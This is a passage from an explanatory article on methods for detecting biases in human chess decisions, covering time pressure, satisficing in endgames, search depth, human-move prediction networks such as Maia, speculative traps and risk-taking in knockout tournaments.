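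The ten-second threshold applies to simple endings in very fast games, and longer thinking time can still improve play elsewhere. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared 20 grandmasters' play in standard and blitz tournaments at the same event, using 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. The standard games allowed an average of three minutes per move and the blitz games 7.5 seconds. The grandmasters' average loss was 0.20 pawns per move in standard games and 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 did worse in blitz. Their mistakes were more frequent and larger in blitz.

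These results are compatible. Someone with a minute left in a three-minute game still has to move quickly, and probably spends little more time on the current move than someone with twenty seconds left. In a standard game, a player can think about a single move for minutes. The grandmaster comparison is also imperfect, because the blitz games reached different positions from the standard games, and opponents who are also short of time may create messier ones.

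The clock also affects which moves people choose. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that predicts human moves from clock information as well as the position. It was 1.34 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3, the strongest published predictor, and 4.92 points more accurate when players were critically short of time. Maia-3's training left out most such moves, so the comparison alone does not show that clock information caused the improvement. But shuffling the new model's clock data cut its lead on these moves by 4.3 points. A study of bias should therefore analyse moves made in the last few seconds separately, or leave them out.

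### Time spent on a move

Time spent thinking is much easier to misread than time left. Anderson and colleagues found that online players with at least 20 seconds left blundered on 4% of their nearly instant moves and on over 8% of moves that took more than three seconds. These rates could be mistaken for evidence that people should think less.

A better explanation is that players think longer when they are unsure. Hard positions cause both long thinking times and blunders, so the two are correlated even if thinking helps, a problem statisticians call confounding. There is good evidence that players adjust their thinking time to the position. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million games and estimated how much a deep engine search improved on a shallow one in each position. Players,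 especially stronger ones, spent longer where the deep search helped more. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that blitz players rated 2000 or above think longest when the best two moves are only about 10 centipawns apart.

Adjusting for difficulty is only a partial remedy because the available measures do not capture enough of it. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) studied more than 215,000 moves by professionals and compared each player's moves within a single game. In games with at least two hours per player, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point drop in the chance of playing the engine's best move. Adjusting for the time left, the amount of search the engine needed and the gap in value between the best two moves reduced that drop only to 1.8 points.

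Sunde and colleagues attribute the remainder to difficulty that players feel but the engine does not measure. They could not observe this feeling, so this is an interpretation, but it is more believable than the idea that thinking makes professionals play worse. Vidulich and Tsang's analysis of eleven world championship matches supports it. Slow moves were generally worse than fast ones, except in the last five moves before a deadline at move 40, when fast moves were worse. Players with plenty of time can move quickly when the answer is clear, but near a deadline they have to move quickly even when it is not.

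Holding thinking time constant can introduce a new error. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, found that players with more time left were slightly less likely to choose the best move. After adjusting for thinking time and difficulty, they found the opposite. Having more time left may help players, but the result could also reflect remaining differences in difficulty. For example, two moves might each take five minutes, one made with ninety minutes left and the other with ten. A player with ten minutes left would spend half of them only on a very hard position, so the second move may be worse even if time pressure did no harm.

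### Comparing people on matched positions

The safest way to compare people is to look at their choices in the same position. Where positions do not recur often enough, the next best option is to compare choices in positions of similar difficulty. Suppose Ann has c = 15 and Ben has c = 30, so Ben has half Ann's odds of blundering in any given position. Suppose also that Ben plays stronger opponents, who give him harder positions.

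| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Blunder rate at β = 0.3 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Blunder rate at β = 0.9 | 37.5% | 23.1% |
| Share of decisions at β = 0.9 | 10% | 50% |
| Raw blunder rate | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| Blunder rate with half the decisions at each β | 20.1% | 12.2% |

The raw rates make Ben look about twice as error-prone as Ann. Applying each player's rates to the same mixture of positions reverses the order, correctly showing Ann as the more error-prone player.

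The same approach can test a suspected bias, such as amateurs' readiness to capture. A researcher could take endgame positions with the same number of legal moves and exactly one blunder, which is a capture in half of the positions and a quiet move in the rest. If amateurs of similar rating, with similar time left, blundered more often in the capture positions, the number of possible blunders could not explain the difference. The captures might still be harder to recognize as blunders, so the researcher should also match how difficult each blunder is to punish. Rating and time left are suitable for matching because both are set before the player sees the position, but thinking time is unsuitable because the player chooses it in response to the position.

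Blunder rates in the same position may depend on the move that led to it. Anderson and colleagues compared blunder rates in common positions after the opponent's two most frequent preceding moves. The rates differed by at least 5 percentage points in more than 10% of these positions, and by at least 20 points in more than 1%. The previous move may draw the player's attention to one part of the board. It may also distinguish players following a good plan from those who stumbled into the position.

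The hardest problem to remove is players' control over which positions they reach. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish scored within 10 centipawns of equality. After adjusting for ratings, Park found that many still favoured one side, typically by about two percentage points of White's score. The same positions tended to favour the same side in two separate groups of accounts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The disadvantaged side also spent longer thinking. These positions may be harder for one side to play, or players who know them unusually well may seek them out. Adjusting for ratings cannot separate these explanations, because a specialist may be much stronger in a favourite opening than their overall rating suggests. Park plans an experiment that assigns positions to players at random.

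## Separating a bias from random error

A player who blunders on 5% of moves, even after adjustment for difficulty, skill and time, may have no bias, because quantal response also produces blunders. To show a bias, a researcher has to find something other than a move's value that predicts which moves people choose. For example, a poker player might take more risks after losing a big pot, even with the same cards and odds.

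Endgames are a good place to look for such patterns. All the winning moves in a tablebase position have the same minimax value, so if only value mattered, players would choose each of them equally often. Salant and Spenkuch found that players instead strongly favour wins that are easy to see over wins that take a long time to work out. People probably judge complicated moves less accurately than simple ones, but that alone does not explain the preference, because the effect of inaccurate judgement depends on how a person turns judgements into a choice.

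### Two ways to choose a move

Salant and Spenkuch describe each move by its value and its complexity. A player who examines a move arrives at a score, which is a guess at the move's value. Over many occasions, the scores for a move spread evenly around an average that depends only on its value, and the spread is wider for more complex moves. A player is therefore more likely to mistake a complex winning move for a draw than to make the same mistake about a simple one. Salant and Spenkuch compare two ways of turning scores into a choice:

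- **Satisficing**, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means examining options one after another and taking the first that seems good enough. The player looks at moves in some random order and plays the first whose score exceeds a fixed aspiration level. If no move does, the player plays the last one examined.
- **Maximising** means scoring at least two moves, and possibly all of them, before playing the one with the highest score.

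Suppose a position has two winning moves, A and B, and one drawing move, C. A win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5. Scores are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the satisficing player accepts any score above 0.75. Now suppose A still wins but becomes harder to judge, so the standard deviation of its scores rises to 0.9.

| Player | Move | Chosen when A is simple | Chosen when A is complex |
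|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | A | 45% | 36% |
| Satisficing | B | 45% | 53% |
| Satisficing | C | 9% | 11% |
| Maximising | A | 48% | 49% |
| Maximising | B | 48% | 46% |
| Maximising | C | 4% | 5% |

The satisficing player accepts A 80% of the time when A is simple and 61% when A is complex. Each extra rejection gives the player another chance to accept one of the remaining moves, so it chooses B more often.

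The maximising player chooses B less often when A is complex than when A is simple. B scores higher than A half the time, however noisy A's score is. If A is simple, B's score is usually high when it exceeds A's, so it exceeds C's as well. When A is complex, B often outscores it only because A's score is very low, and B may still score lower than C. The effect is larger when there are many winning moves, because the noisiest move then tends to have the highest score.

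Salant and Spenkuch prove that these directions do not depend on the particular numbers. When one winning move becomes more complex, a satisficing player chooses the other winning moves more often, and a maximising player never chooses them more often. The proof covers any number of moves and many noise distributions, as long as the aspiration level lies between the average scores of losing and winning moves. A researcher can therefore test the two models against each other without knowing the aspiration level, the amount of noise or the order in which players examine moves.

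### Measuring complexity

The test needs a measure of how hard a move is to judge. Salant and Spenkuch reason that judging a move means working through what could follow it, so a move is more complex when more could follow. They measure this complexity in two ways, neither of which depends on what people choose. Depth is the number of moves by both players until checkmate, if the winner goes for the quickest mate and the loser holds out as long as possible. Width is the number of legal replies the opponent has to the move.

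To check that these measures capture difficulty, they ran an online experiment with 3,966 chess players in 2023. Each participant saw up to 25 endgame positions with one move highlighted and had between 5 and 45 seconds to decide whether it won, drew or lost. Every correct answer earned a ticket in a raffle for gift certificates. Participants never had to say which move they would play, so the experiment measured how well they judged moves separately from how they chose them.

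The participants misjudged 31% of winning and losing moves. An increase of one standard deviation in depth (about 14 moves) raised the error rate by 9 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in width (about five replies) raised it by only 2. Depth also predicted errors when Salant and Spenkuch compared different moves by the same piece in the same position. In that comparison, width had no clear effect among the Lichess users in the experiment once depth was taken into account.

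### The endgame choices

For the main test, Salant and Spenkuch used about 227 million choices from rated Lichess games played between 2013 and 2020. Each position had at most six pieces, at least one winning move, and at least one that gave up the win. They left out each player's first thousand endgame moves from winning positions to avoid studying people who were still learning, which left about 237,000 players.

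On average, 15.5 of these players' 20.6 legal moves kept the win. They gave up the win on only about 6% of turns, roughly a quarter of the rate that random choice would produce. They went on to win 74% of the time after a move that kept the win, but only 31% of the time after a mistake.

Salant and Spenkuch then compared choices in positions that had the same numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves, and in which all the other winning and losing moves had the same depths. They also allowed for differences between players. Increasing a winning move's depth by one standard deviation, about 18 moves, lowered the chance that players chose it by 13.9 percentage points. *Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022), an earlier version of the study, estimated that two extra moves of depth, one by each side, made players 10% to 24% less likely to choose a winning move.

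The pattern reversed for losing moves. Players almost never chose them, but they chose complex ones more often than simple ones, as both versions of the theory predict for satisficing players. Extra noise makes these players less likely to choose a move that usually looks good enough and more likely to choose one that usually doesn't.

The decisive measure is the change in the chance of choosing a different winning move when one winning move becomes more complex. The table gives this change in percentage points.

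| Choices included | Per extra move of depth | Per extra reply |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.50 | +0.54 |
| No drawing moves available | +1.52 | +0.81 |
| Simplest winning move left out | +0.32 | +0.41 |
| Every winning move complex | +0.91 | +0.10 |
| Ten legal moves or fewer | +1.64 | +0.16 |
| Long time limits | +1.78 | +0.67 |

Every estimate is positive, as satisficing predicts, and at least several times its standard error. The estimates stay positive even when players have few moves to compare or plenty of time, which is when maximising should be easiest. Much of the effect of depth comes from players who spot an easy win and take it, since the effect falls by almost four fifths when the simplest winning move is left out.

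An average like this could come from a minority of players who satisfice strongly. Salant and Spenkuch therefore repeated the test separately for each of the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 choices. The estimate was positive for more than 97% of them on either measure of complexity, and the test rejected maximising for more than 80%. If everyone maximised, the test would reject it by chance for at most about 5% of them. Players for whom the test did not reject maximising may still not be maximisers, since 1,000 choices may be too few to tell.

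The results mostly held in a much smaller set of international tournament games. Of 20 estimates, 16 were statistically significant and had the same sign as in the Lichess data. The other four were too imprecise to have a clear sign.

### Maximisers who avoid complexity

Salant and Spenkuch reject maximising in the form they define, but some other kinds of maximiser could produce the same pattern. For example, a player who likes to win quickly values a deep win less than a short one, so avoiding the deep win is not an error of any kind.

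Salant and Spenkuch deal with this possibility in two ways. First, they look at positions where every winning move is at least 50 moves from mate, because players can hardly rank such moves by speed. Second, they compare winning moves of equal depth but different width. At a given depth, games end slightly sooner after wider moves, which allow more replies and so give the loser more ways to go wrong. A player in a hurry should therefore prefer wider moves, but players avoided them. The second test answers the objection well, although it relies on width, which had the weaker link to difficulty in the experiment.

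A maximiser might also fail to notice complex moves. The theory assumes that complexity does not affect which moves a player considers, or in what order. But chess players learn to look first at forcing moves such as checks, which leave the opponent few replies. If a player stops considering a winning move when it becomes wider, they will choose the other winning moves more often, even if they compare the remaining moves carefully.

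A third kind of maximiser marks down moves that are hard to judge, because it knows its scores for them are unreliable. It would choose a clear win over an apparent win that might have a flaw. The theory also excludes this player, by assuming that complexity widens the spread of a move's scores without lowering their average. The data therefore show that most players are not maximisers whose scores are right on average and whose set of candidate moves doesn't depend on complexity. The data fit satisficing well, but they do not prove that players stop at the first acceptable move.

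The pattern is not always a bias. A player who chooses an easy win over a difficult one still has a winning position. The preference does harm when a player rejects a difficult winning move and settles for a draw, and mistakes became more common as the easiest available win became deeper. Even then, stopping the search early may be sensible, because the players spent an average of 1.7 seconds per move and had other moves to save time for.

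Other patterns in the same data can be explained without a bias. In the earlier version of the study, Salant and Spenkuch found that replacing one losing move with a drawing move raised the rate of mistakes by 0.84 percentage points, or 14%. Blunder potential stays the same, because both moves give up the win. But a draw is closer in value to a win than a loss is, so ordinary quantal response predicts that players will confuse a drawing move with a winning one more often. The number of legal moves made almost no difference once the mix of winning, drawing and losing moves was held constant, which counts against the idea that players become overwhelmed by choice.

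### How far players look ahead

Satisficing in this sense is about how many moves a player examines. A player can also stop too early while examining a single move, by following its consequences for a few turns and missing what comes next. Tamal Biswas and Regan measured this second kind of early stopping using the engine's scores at different search depths, which show how deep a search must go before a mistake becomes visible.

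*Depth of Satisficing* illustrates the method with a game from the 2008 world championship match, in which Vladimir Kramnik made a capture that lost to a trap set by Viswanathan Anand. Stockfish scores the capture as good for Kramnik from depth 9 to 14. At depth 15, it finds a knight move that wins for Anand. Biswas and Regan infer that Kramnik stopped at the equivalent of depth 14, the last depth at which the capture looked good, and call this the depth of satisficing.

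Many mistakes don't look best at any depth, so Biswas and Regan also compare averages. At each depth, they plot the average loss of the moves played by a group of players and the average loss of the engine's final choices. At shallow depths, the mistaken moves often look better. The depth where the two curves cross is the group's depth of satisficing.

They applied this to 1.08 million moves from more than 17,500 tournament games. With both Stockfish and Komodo, the crossing point rose steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to just above 10 for the best players. It was lower in moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time, than in moves 9 to 25. *Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data* (2016), the conference paper on this work, emphasises that the method distinguishes stronger players from weaker ones using only the moves on which they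 erred, because strong players' mistakes, besides being rarer, are harder to expose.

A change in a move's score during the search can also affect whether players find it. Players rated around 2700 found the best move 70% of the time when it looked about as good at shallow depths as at the end, but only 30% of the time when it looked poor until late in the search. Quantal response based only on final values cannot produce this difference unless the second group of positions also had alternatives closer in value to the best move.

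Engine depth does not measure how many moves a person looks ahead. In Kramnik's game, Anand's winning knight move comes on the twelfth ply, counting from the capture, but Stockfish needed a depth-15 search to find the win. At the same nominal depth, the engine also checks far more side lines than a person could. Stronger players also usually face stronger opponents, who set deeper traps, so some of the rise with rating may come from the positions rather than from the players' thinking.

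Regan earlier tried to give each player a habitual search depth, with random variation from move to move, but the model did not fit. Different starting points led to different answers, and the estimated depth often drifted towards zero whatever the players' skill. Regan concluded that how far people look ahead depends largely on the position. For example, Kramnik's capture looked good at six consecutive depths, which gave him little reason to keep searching.

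### Inferring a search budget

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) object that in quantal response, the chance of choosing an action depends on its true value but not on how hard that value is to find. In their example, a person in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. In a second maze, the orange star is just as far away but the route is harder to find, so the person settles for the blue one. An observer who ignores the difficulty of the search might think the person's tastes had changed.

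Their model makes the amount of search a hidden quantity, β, and estimates how it varies among people:

P(a | s) = Σ p(β) × P(a | s, β), summed over all values of β

Here s is the position and a is a move. P(a | s, β) is the chance that someone would choose a after β steps of search, and p(β) is the share of decisions on which players of a certain kind search for β steps. The researcher chooses the values of p(β) that make the observed moves most likely. The calculation is practical because a 100-step search includes every shorter search, so a single run gives the predictions for all of them.

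Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on maze routes generated by five simulated agents with search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The model recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next steps, compared with 20% for quantal response. But because the agents followed the model's own rules, this test shows that the fitting method works without showing that people search this way.

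For chess, Jacob and colleagues started with a neural network that imitates human moves. They then added Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and concentrates on the moves that look most promising. The final choice favours moves that people often play or that the search rates highly.

| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Imitation, no search | 42.06% |
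| Same search budget for everyone | 43.64% |
| Inferred balance between imitation and search, by player's rating | 43.77% |
| Inferred search budget, by player's rating | 44.17% |

The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and for games with longer time limits. All three results make sense, and the model was not built to produce them. The second adds less evidence than it seems to, because most games are between players of similar strength, so an opponent's rating also roughly indicates the player's own.

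Inferring budgets gains only about half a percentage point over using a single budget for everyone. Jacob and colleagues did not test quantal response on the chess data, so the chess results do not show how much better their model is than quantal response. The imitation network already reflects much of the thinking behind human moves, so a budget of zero means that search adds nothing to the network's prediction, even if the player thought about the move.

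### Predicting human moves

Shallow search may contribute to human error, but people's mistakes are not simply those of a shallow engine. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* compared human moves with those of Stockfish versions limited to search depths from 1 to 15. These versions chose the same move as the human player only 33% to 41% of the time. Every version, even the shallowest, matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100.

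The Maia networks learn directly from human games, without relying on a theory. The original version had nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow range of ratings. Given a position, a network estimates the probability that a person of that strength would play each move. People played the move with the highest probability about half the time. Each network predicted moves best for players whose ratings were close to those in its training games, so the networks had learned something about particular levels of skill.

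Maia-2, the single network for all ratings, also takes the opponent's rating into account. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3, which represents each square of the board separately and learns how squares relate to one another. They compared the main models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, leaving out the first ten moves of each game and positions reached after a player had fallen below 30 seconds on the clock.

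| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Maia, network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |

Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Accuracy figures are comparable only when they come from the same positions, and the 53.25% that Tang and colleagues reported for Maia-2 comes from a different test set. The model with clock information described earlier is slightly more accurate than Maia-3.

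No model could predict every move, because the same person may play different moves in the same position on different days. But the 43% of moves that Maia-3 misses are not all random, since some depend on information the model is not given, such as who is playing. *Matilda* (2026) reports that training a Maia network further on one person's games raises accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, provided there are at least 5,000 games. A habit that looks like random error in a large group may therefore be quite predictable in an individual. *Amadeus* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model could identify players from their moves alone.

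Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted human moves substantially more accurately when it could see the previous seven board positions as well as the current one. Seeing more than seven made no significant difference. Apart from special rules such as repetition, a position's minimax value does not depend on how it arose, so the earlier positions would be nearly useless for prediction if people made only random errors around the values of the moves. The improvement fits Anderson and colleagues' finding that blunder rates in a position can depend on the move that led to it.

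Accuracy can be the wrong measure for studying how people choose. Suppose a player faces the same position many times and plays one move 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that always predicts the first move is right 60% of the time. A model that picks randomly between the two moves with the player's own frequencies describes the player's choices better but is right only 52% of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found this conflict in models of 16 world champions, where adding a small amount of search made the models worse at predicting individual moves but better at reproducing each champion's overall style.

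### From prediction to cause

Accurate prediction can show that a mistake is systematic. Bad moves are generally harder to predict than good ones because there are usually many bad moves to choose from. If a network correctly predicts that 60% of players at some level will make the same losing move, their errors cannot be independent slips spread over all the bad moves. Comparing a network with a simpler theory can also show how much of the pattern in players' moves the theory leaves unexplained. If quantal response predicts 45% of a set of moves and Maia-3 predicts 57%, something besides the engine's values and random error must explain the difference.

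The network does not show what that something is. Suppose 60% of club players in a certain position capture a pawn and turn a win into a draw. They may like captures for their own sake, or they may have stopped looking one ply before the reply that saves the opponent. They may have examined the capture first and found it good enough, or they may be following a rule that works in most positions of this type. A network trained on their games would predict the capture equally well in all four cases, because it learns only how often people choose each move.

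Looking inside the network helps only a little. Monroe and colleagues found parts of Maia-3 that respond to familiar tactics, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, but they describe these results as preliminary. Even a complete account of how the network predicts a capture would not show that people choose the capture for the same reason, because the network may rely on a different clue that happens to accompany the human mistake.

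To find the cause, a researcher has to change the position so that the explanations predict different results. If the players stopped looking too soon, they should make the mistake less often when the saving reply comes a ply earlier. If they like captures, they should make it less often when the losing move is a quiet one that loses as much value and is equally hard to see through. If they took the first acceptable move, making one of the winning moves harder to judge should lead more of them to capture the pawn and more of them to play the other winning moves.

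Maia-3 can help the researcher choose which changes to test, but its predictions are least reliable for positions unlike those in its training games, and specially constructed positions often differ from those. The researcher therefore has to test the changed positions on human players or, as Salant and Spenkuch did, find natural versions of them in recorded games.

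## Checking whether a departure from the engine was a mistake

An engine chooses its move assuming perfect replies, but a move that is equal or slightly worse in theory can win more points against a person who is likely to go wrong. A researcher who counts every such move as an error will mistake skill against human opponents for bias.

### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

Suppose a player can choose between two moves. Move A leads to a certain draw, worth 0.5 points. Move B is also a theoretical draw, but the opponent goes wrong 30% of the time and then loses. The expected score of B is

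0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

A tablebase gives both moves the same value, but move B is worth 0.15 points more. Anderson and colleagues mention the term "speculative play" for this kind of choice between two drawing moves.

The calculation assumes that only the opponent can make a losing mistake. If the opponent makes one with probability p and the player makes one with probability q, the expected score of B is 0.5 + (p − q)/2. With p at 30% and q at 10%, its expected score is 0.60. B beats the certain draw whenever p is greater than q, so complications usually favor the stronger player.

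Now suppose that B loses against the correct reply. If the opponent finds that reply, the player gets nothing, and if the opponent misses it, the player wins. The expected score is then p, so B pays only if the opponent misses the reply more than half the time. At 30%, B is worth 0.3 points, and choosing it over the draw throws away 0.2. In general, a losing move pays when

p > (value of A) / (value of the position after the opponent's mistake)

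| Value of safe move A | Result if the opponent misses the reply | B pays if the opponent misses it more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Win | 50% of the time |
| 0.5 | Win or draw, equally likely | 67% of the time |
| 0.5 | Draw | Never pays |
| 0.1 | Win | 10% of the time |
| 0.1 | Draw | 20% of the time |

A player in a nearly lost position can therefore set a trap that the engine rates as a bad move and still be choosing well. The same trap would be a mistake in a level position unless the opponent were very likely to fall into it.

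The player had to choose a move before knowing whether the opponent would fall for the trap, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether the choice was a mistake. The researcher needs to estimate p, the probability that the opponent misses the reply, from other games, for example by counting how often players with the opponent's rating miss it in the same position. If too few games reach that position, a model of human moves such as Maia-3 can give a rough estimate.

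A player who habitually chooses complicated moves could be speculating that the opponent will err, or could just enjoy complications. Comparing the player's games against opponents of different strengths can help distinguish these explanations. A speculating player should choose complicated moves more often against weaker opponents, while one who just enjoys complications should choose them against everybody. A player may also speculate but overestimate how often opponents err, which is itself a bias. In that case, the speculative moves will score less on average than the safe moves would have.

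### An engine as strong as the players

Comparing grandmasters with a much stronger engine mixes the limits of any player of their strength with the habits peculiar to people. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, tried to separate the two by adding a second engine about as strong as the players.

Strittmatter and colleagues used 1,982 tournament games from 2014 to 2017 in which both players were rated at least 2500 and had at least two hours each. They excluded each player's first fifteen moves, which often come from memory, and this left 106,391 positions. In each position, Stockfish 8 limited to depth 12 chose a benchmark move. They estimated its rating at about 2700, close to the players' average of 2679. The same program at depth 21, with an estimated rating of 3150, then scored both that move and the human's. If the human's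 move lost 0.1 pawns and the weaker engine's lost 0.3, the human had departed from the benchmark and done better.

The two moves were equally good in 60.2% of positions. The human's move was better in 17.5% and worse in 22.3%, so about 44% of the departures were improvements. Strittmatter and colleagues also compared moves by the same player within the same game. The next table shows how the shares changed with the circumstances in that comparison, in percentage points.

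| Circumstance | All departures | Human better | Human worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half a pawn ahead | +8.0 | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| More than half a pawn behind | +0.6 | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| One more hour left on the clock | +1.4 | +3.9 | −2.5 |
| Ten more moves already played | −1.9 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Position takes the engine ten seconds longer | +2.8 | +1.2 | +1.5 |

Time pressure made players worse relative to the benchmark, as one would expect. Later in the game they improved on the engine less often, which may reflect fatigue. Complex positions led to more departures, both good and bad. Each extra minute spent on a move went with 2.2 points more departures, of which 0.7 were better than the engine's move and 1.5 were worse. This contradicts the abstract, which says that faster decisions went with more departures.

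"Better" here means that the depth-21 engine gave the move a higher score. Strittmatter and colleagues did not test whether these departures won more games. Their method also cannot identify successful gambles, because the engine scores each move as if the opponent will reply well. A trap that worked against most grandmasters would still count as worse if the engine found the way out. The 17.5% shows that people often find good moves that a shallow search misses, while the 22.3% may include some sensible gambles. Strittmatter and colleagues accept that players may have been allowing for their opponents' likely errors.

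The results for players who are ahead or behind need care. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that players who are ahead may accept a slightly worse move to reduce risk or complexity. That would often be sensible, but their main measure counts a loss of a few hundredths of a pawn the same as a blunder. When they left out positions scored exactly 0.00, many of which lead to repetition, the increase in worse moves by players who were ahead fell from 7.9 to 4.5 points.

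Players' apparent improvement when behind may come partly from comparing moves within a game. A player who blunders in a level position is behind from then on. The blunder counts against their play in level positions, which makes their later moves look good by comparison. Strittmatter and colleagues argue that the engine benchmark rules out such mechanical effects, but only the human's moves affect the course of the game, not the benchmark engine's. When they dropped the within-game comparison, players who were behind did worse on balance than players in level positions.

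The number of departures also depends on the engine. With Komodo at depth 12 as the benchmark, the circumstances had similar effects, but the share of moves that differed in quality fell from 40% to 27%.

### Level for the engine, uneven for people

If people find some positions harder than the engine's score suggests, a player can gain by steering towards them. Park measured the size of such differences in nearly level opening positions, which came up 16.1 million times in a sample of Lichess games from October 2025. For each position, Park calculated the skew, which is the difference between White's average score and the score that the players' ratings predicted.

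The largest engine advantage that Park allowed, 10 centipawns, is worth only 0.009 points on the Lichess curve, about half the typical skew of 0.018. In 71 positions, the skew was at least 0.05 in the same direction in both of Park's account groups. Park equates 0.05 with a rating lead of about 50 points. Only four positions reached 0.10 in both groups, and two of those were consecutive in one forced line.

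Some of the 71 positions are sharp gambits with obvious ways to go wrong, but others are quiet, with no immediate tactics. Differences within the 10-centipawn band explained only about 2% of the variation in skew between positions from the same opening family. Skews from October 2025 also predicted those from June 2026 with a slope of 0.90, where 1 would mean that they carried over in full. The slope was about 1 in games between accounts that had not appeared in the October data.

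So a player who gives up 10 centipawns to reach a position with a favourable skew may be making a good decision. But if the skew comes from players who have prepared the position, someone who enters it without preparation should not expect the same advantage. Thinking times do not show whether preparation explains the skew. In the 71 positions, the side with the better results took about 2.5 seconds and the other side took 4.2, compared with 3.2 for players in neutral positions from the same openings. The faster play could come from an easier task or from moves learned at home.

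Park's study has other limits. All the games come from one site, 76% of the data is from blitz, and there were too few slow games to give a useful estimate. The positions are common ones from roughly the first ten moves. The study also did not measure the quality of the moves that followed, so it does not show that the disadvantaged side made more mistakes.

### When a draw is enough

The value of a draw to the player depends on the tournament. Suppose one move gives a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss, while a safer move gives 10%, 85% and 5%.

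| What the player needs | Risky move | Safe move |
|---|---|---|
| As many points as possible | 0.65 points | 0.525 points |
| At least a draw | 80% chance of success | 95% chance of success |
| A win | 50% chance of success | 10% chance of success |

A player who needs only a draw should choose the safe move, although it lowers the expected score by an eighth of a point. Without knowing the standings, a researcher could mistake this for excessive caution.

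Data from knockout tournaments can separate the two. *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess* (Carow and Witzig, 2024) analyzes about 162,000 moves from six World Cups held between 2013 and 2023. Most matches began with two slow games, and a tied match went to pairs of faster games. A player who lost the first game of a pair had to win the second, while the opponent needed only a draw. If the score was still level after all the pairs, a single "Armageddon" game decided the match, and Black advanced if it was drawn.

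About 19,500 of the moves came from players who had to win. A researcher could compare these with the same players' moves in ordinary games and with moves by opponents who needed a draw, using positions of similar value and difficulty. A player who is cautious by habit should be cautious in all three situations, while one who responds to the standings should take more risk when they need a win. Carow and Witzig's estimates compare moves within a game, so they do not show whether players take more risk overall when they need a win.

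The researchers found that risk changed during games. To measure risk, they trained a neural network on about 2 million games to predict how much value a strong player would lose in any position. They count a move as risky if this predicted loss varies a lot across the opponent's five best replies. In one game from 2021, Black played Stockfish's fifth choice, which had a variance of 23, instead of its first choice, which had a variance of 445. Stockfish scored the move as a sizeable mistake, but the move left Black with a more predictable task.

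After a mistake of at least 50 centipawns, a player's next move was about 10% riskier by this measure. Carow and Witzig interpret this as loss aversion, in which people take more risk to recover a loss than to make an equal gain. Based on the break-even calculation, players might also take more risk because they are now losing and have less to lose from a gamble. The comparison did not hold the current score constant, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations. A better test would compare level positions reached after the player had lost an advantage through a mistake with level positions reached without one. The incentives would be the same in both, so extra risk after the mistake would point to loss aversion.

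### Saving time on the clock

In the World Cup games, players chose the engine's top move 51% of the time in slow games and 45% in the fastest. Some of the extra departures were probably errors, but a slightly worse move can be sensible if it saves time for later. For example, a quick move that scores 0.02 points less than the best move but saves ten seconds is the right choice if those ten seconds will add more than 0.02 points to the player's expected score over the rest of the game.

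Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, estimated both sides of this trade-off using about 25 million Lichess moves from games that gave each player between 15 seconds and 15 minutes. Howard estimated how much losing a second lowered a player's chance of winning from how often players won with different amounts of time left and different engine scores. To estimate the benefit of thinking longer, Howard compared similar moves under different time limits to see how much extra thought improved them.

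For the strongest players, Howard could not detect a difference between the benefit of spending another second on a move and the benefit of saving it for later. Weaker players spent too long on their moves, especially when they had little time left. This was a mistake in how they used the clock, which a study of move quality alone would not detect. Lichess warns players who are short of time with a beep and a change in clock colour. After the warning, they moved faster and made larger errors. Howard considers this an improvement because they had been too slow before.

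These are averages, and failing to detect a difference does not prove that strong players use every second well. To check a particular habit, a researcher needs the time left before and after each move, along with the results of similar games. If amateurs capture too often only when their clocks are low, they may be simplifying to save time, but time pressure is a poor explanation if they do it just as much with plenty of time left. The same test applies to satisficing, which also saves time.

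Time pressure also changes the kind of move people choose. Carow and Witzig studied the switch to faster tie-breaks and estimated that each minute less on the clock made moves 0.12% less risky, or about 7% for an hour less. The effect was more than twice as large for players who had to win. They point out that players may dislike risk more when hurried, or may avoid difficult positions because they know they won't have time to solve them, but their data do not show which.

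### Preferring familiar positions

Players often choose an opening they know over one the engine scores slightly higher, and the engine's score doesn't account for that familiarity. If the familiar opening is 20 centipawns worse, the expected loss is about 0.018 points by the Lichess curve. A player who scores 0.04 points above what their rating predicts in that opening still gains by choosing it.

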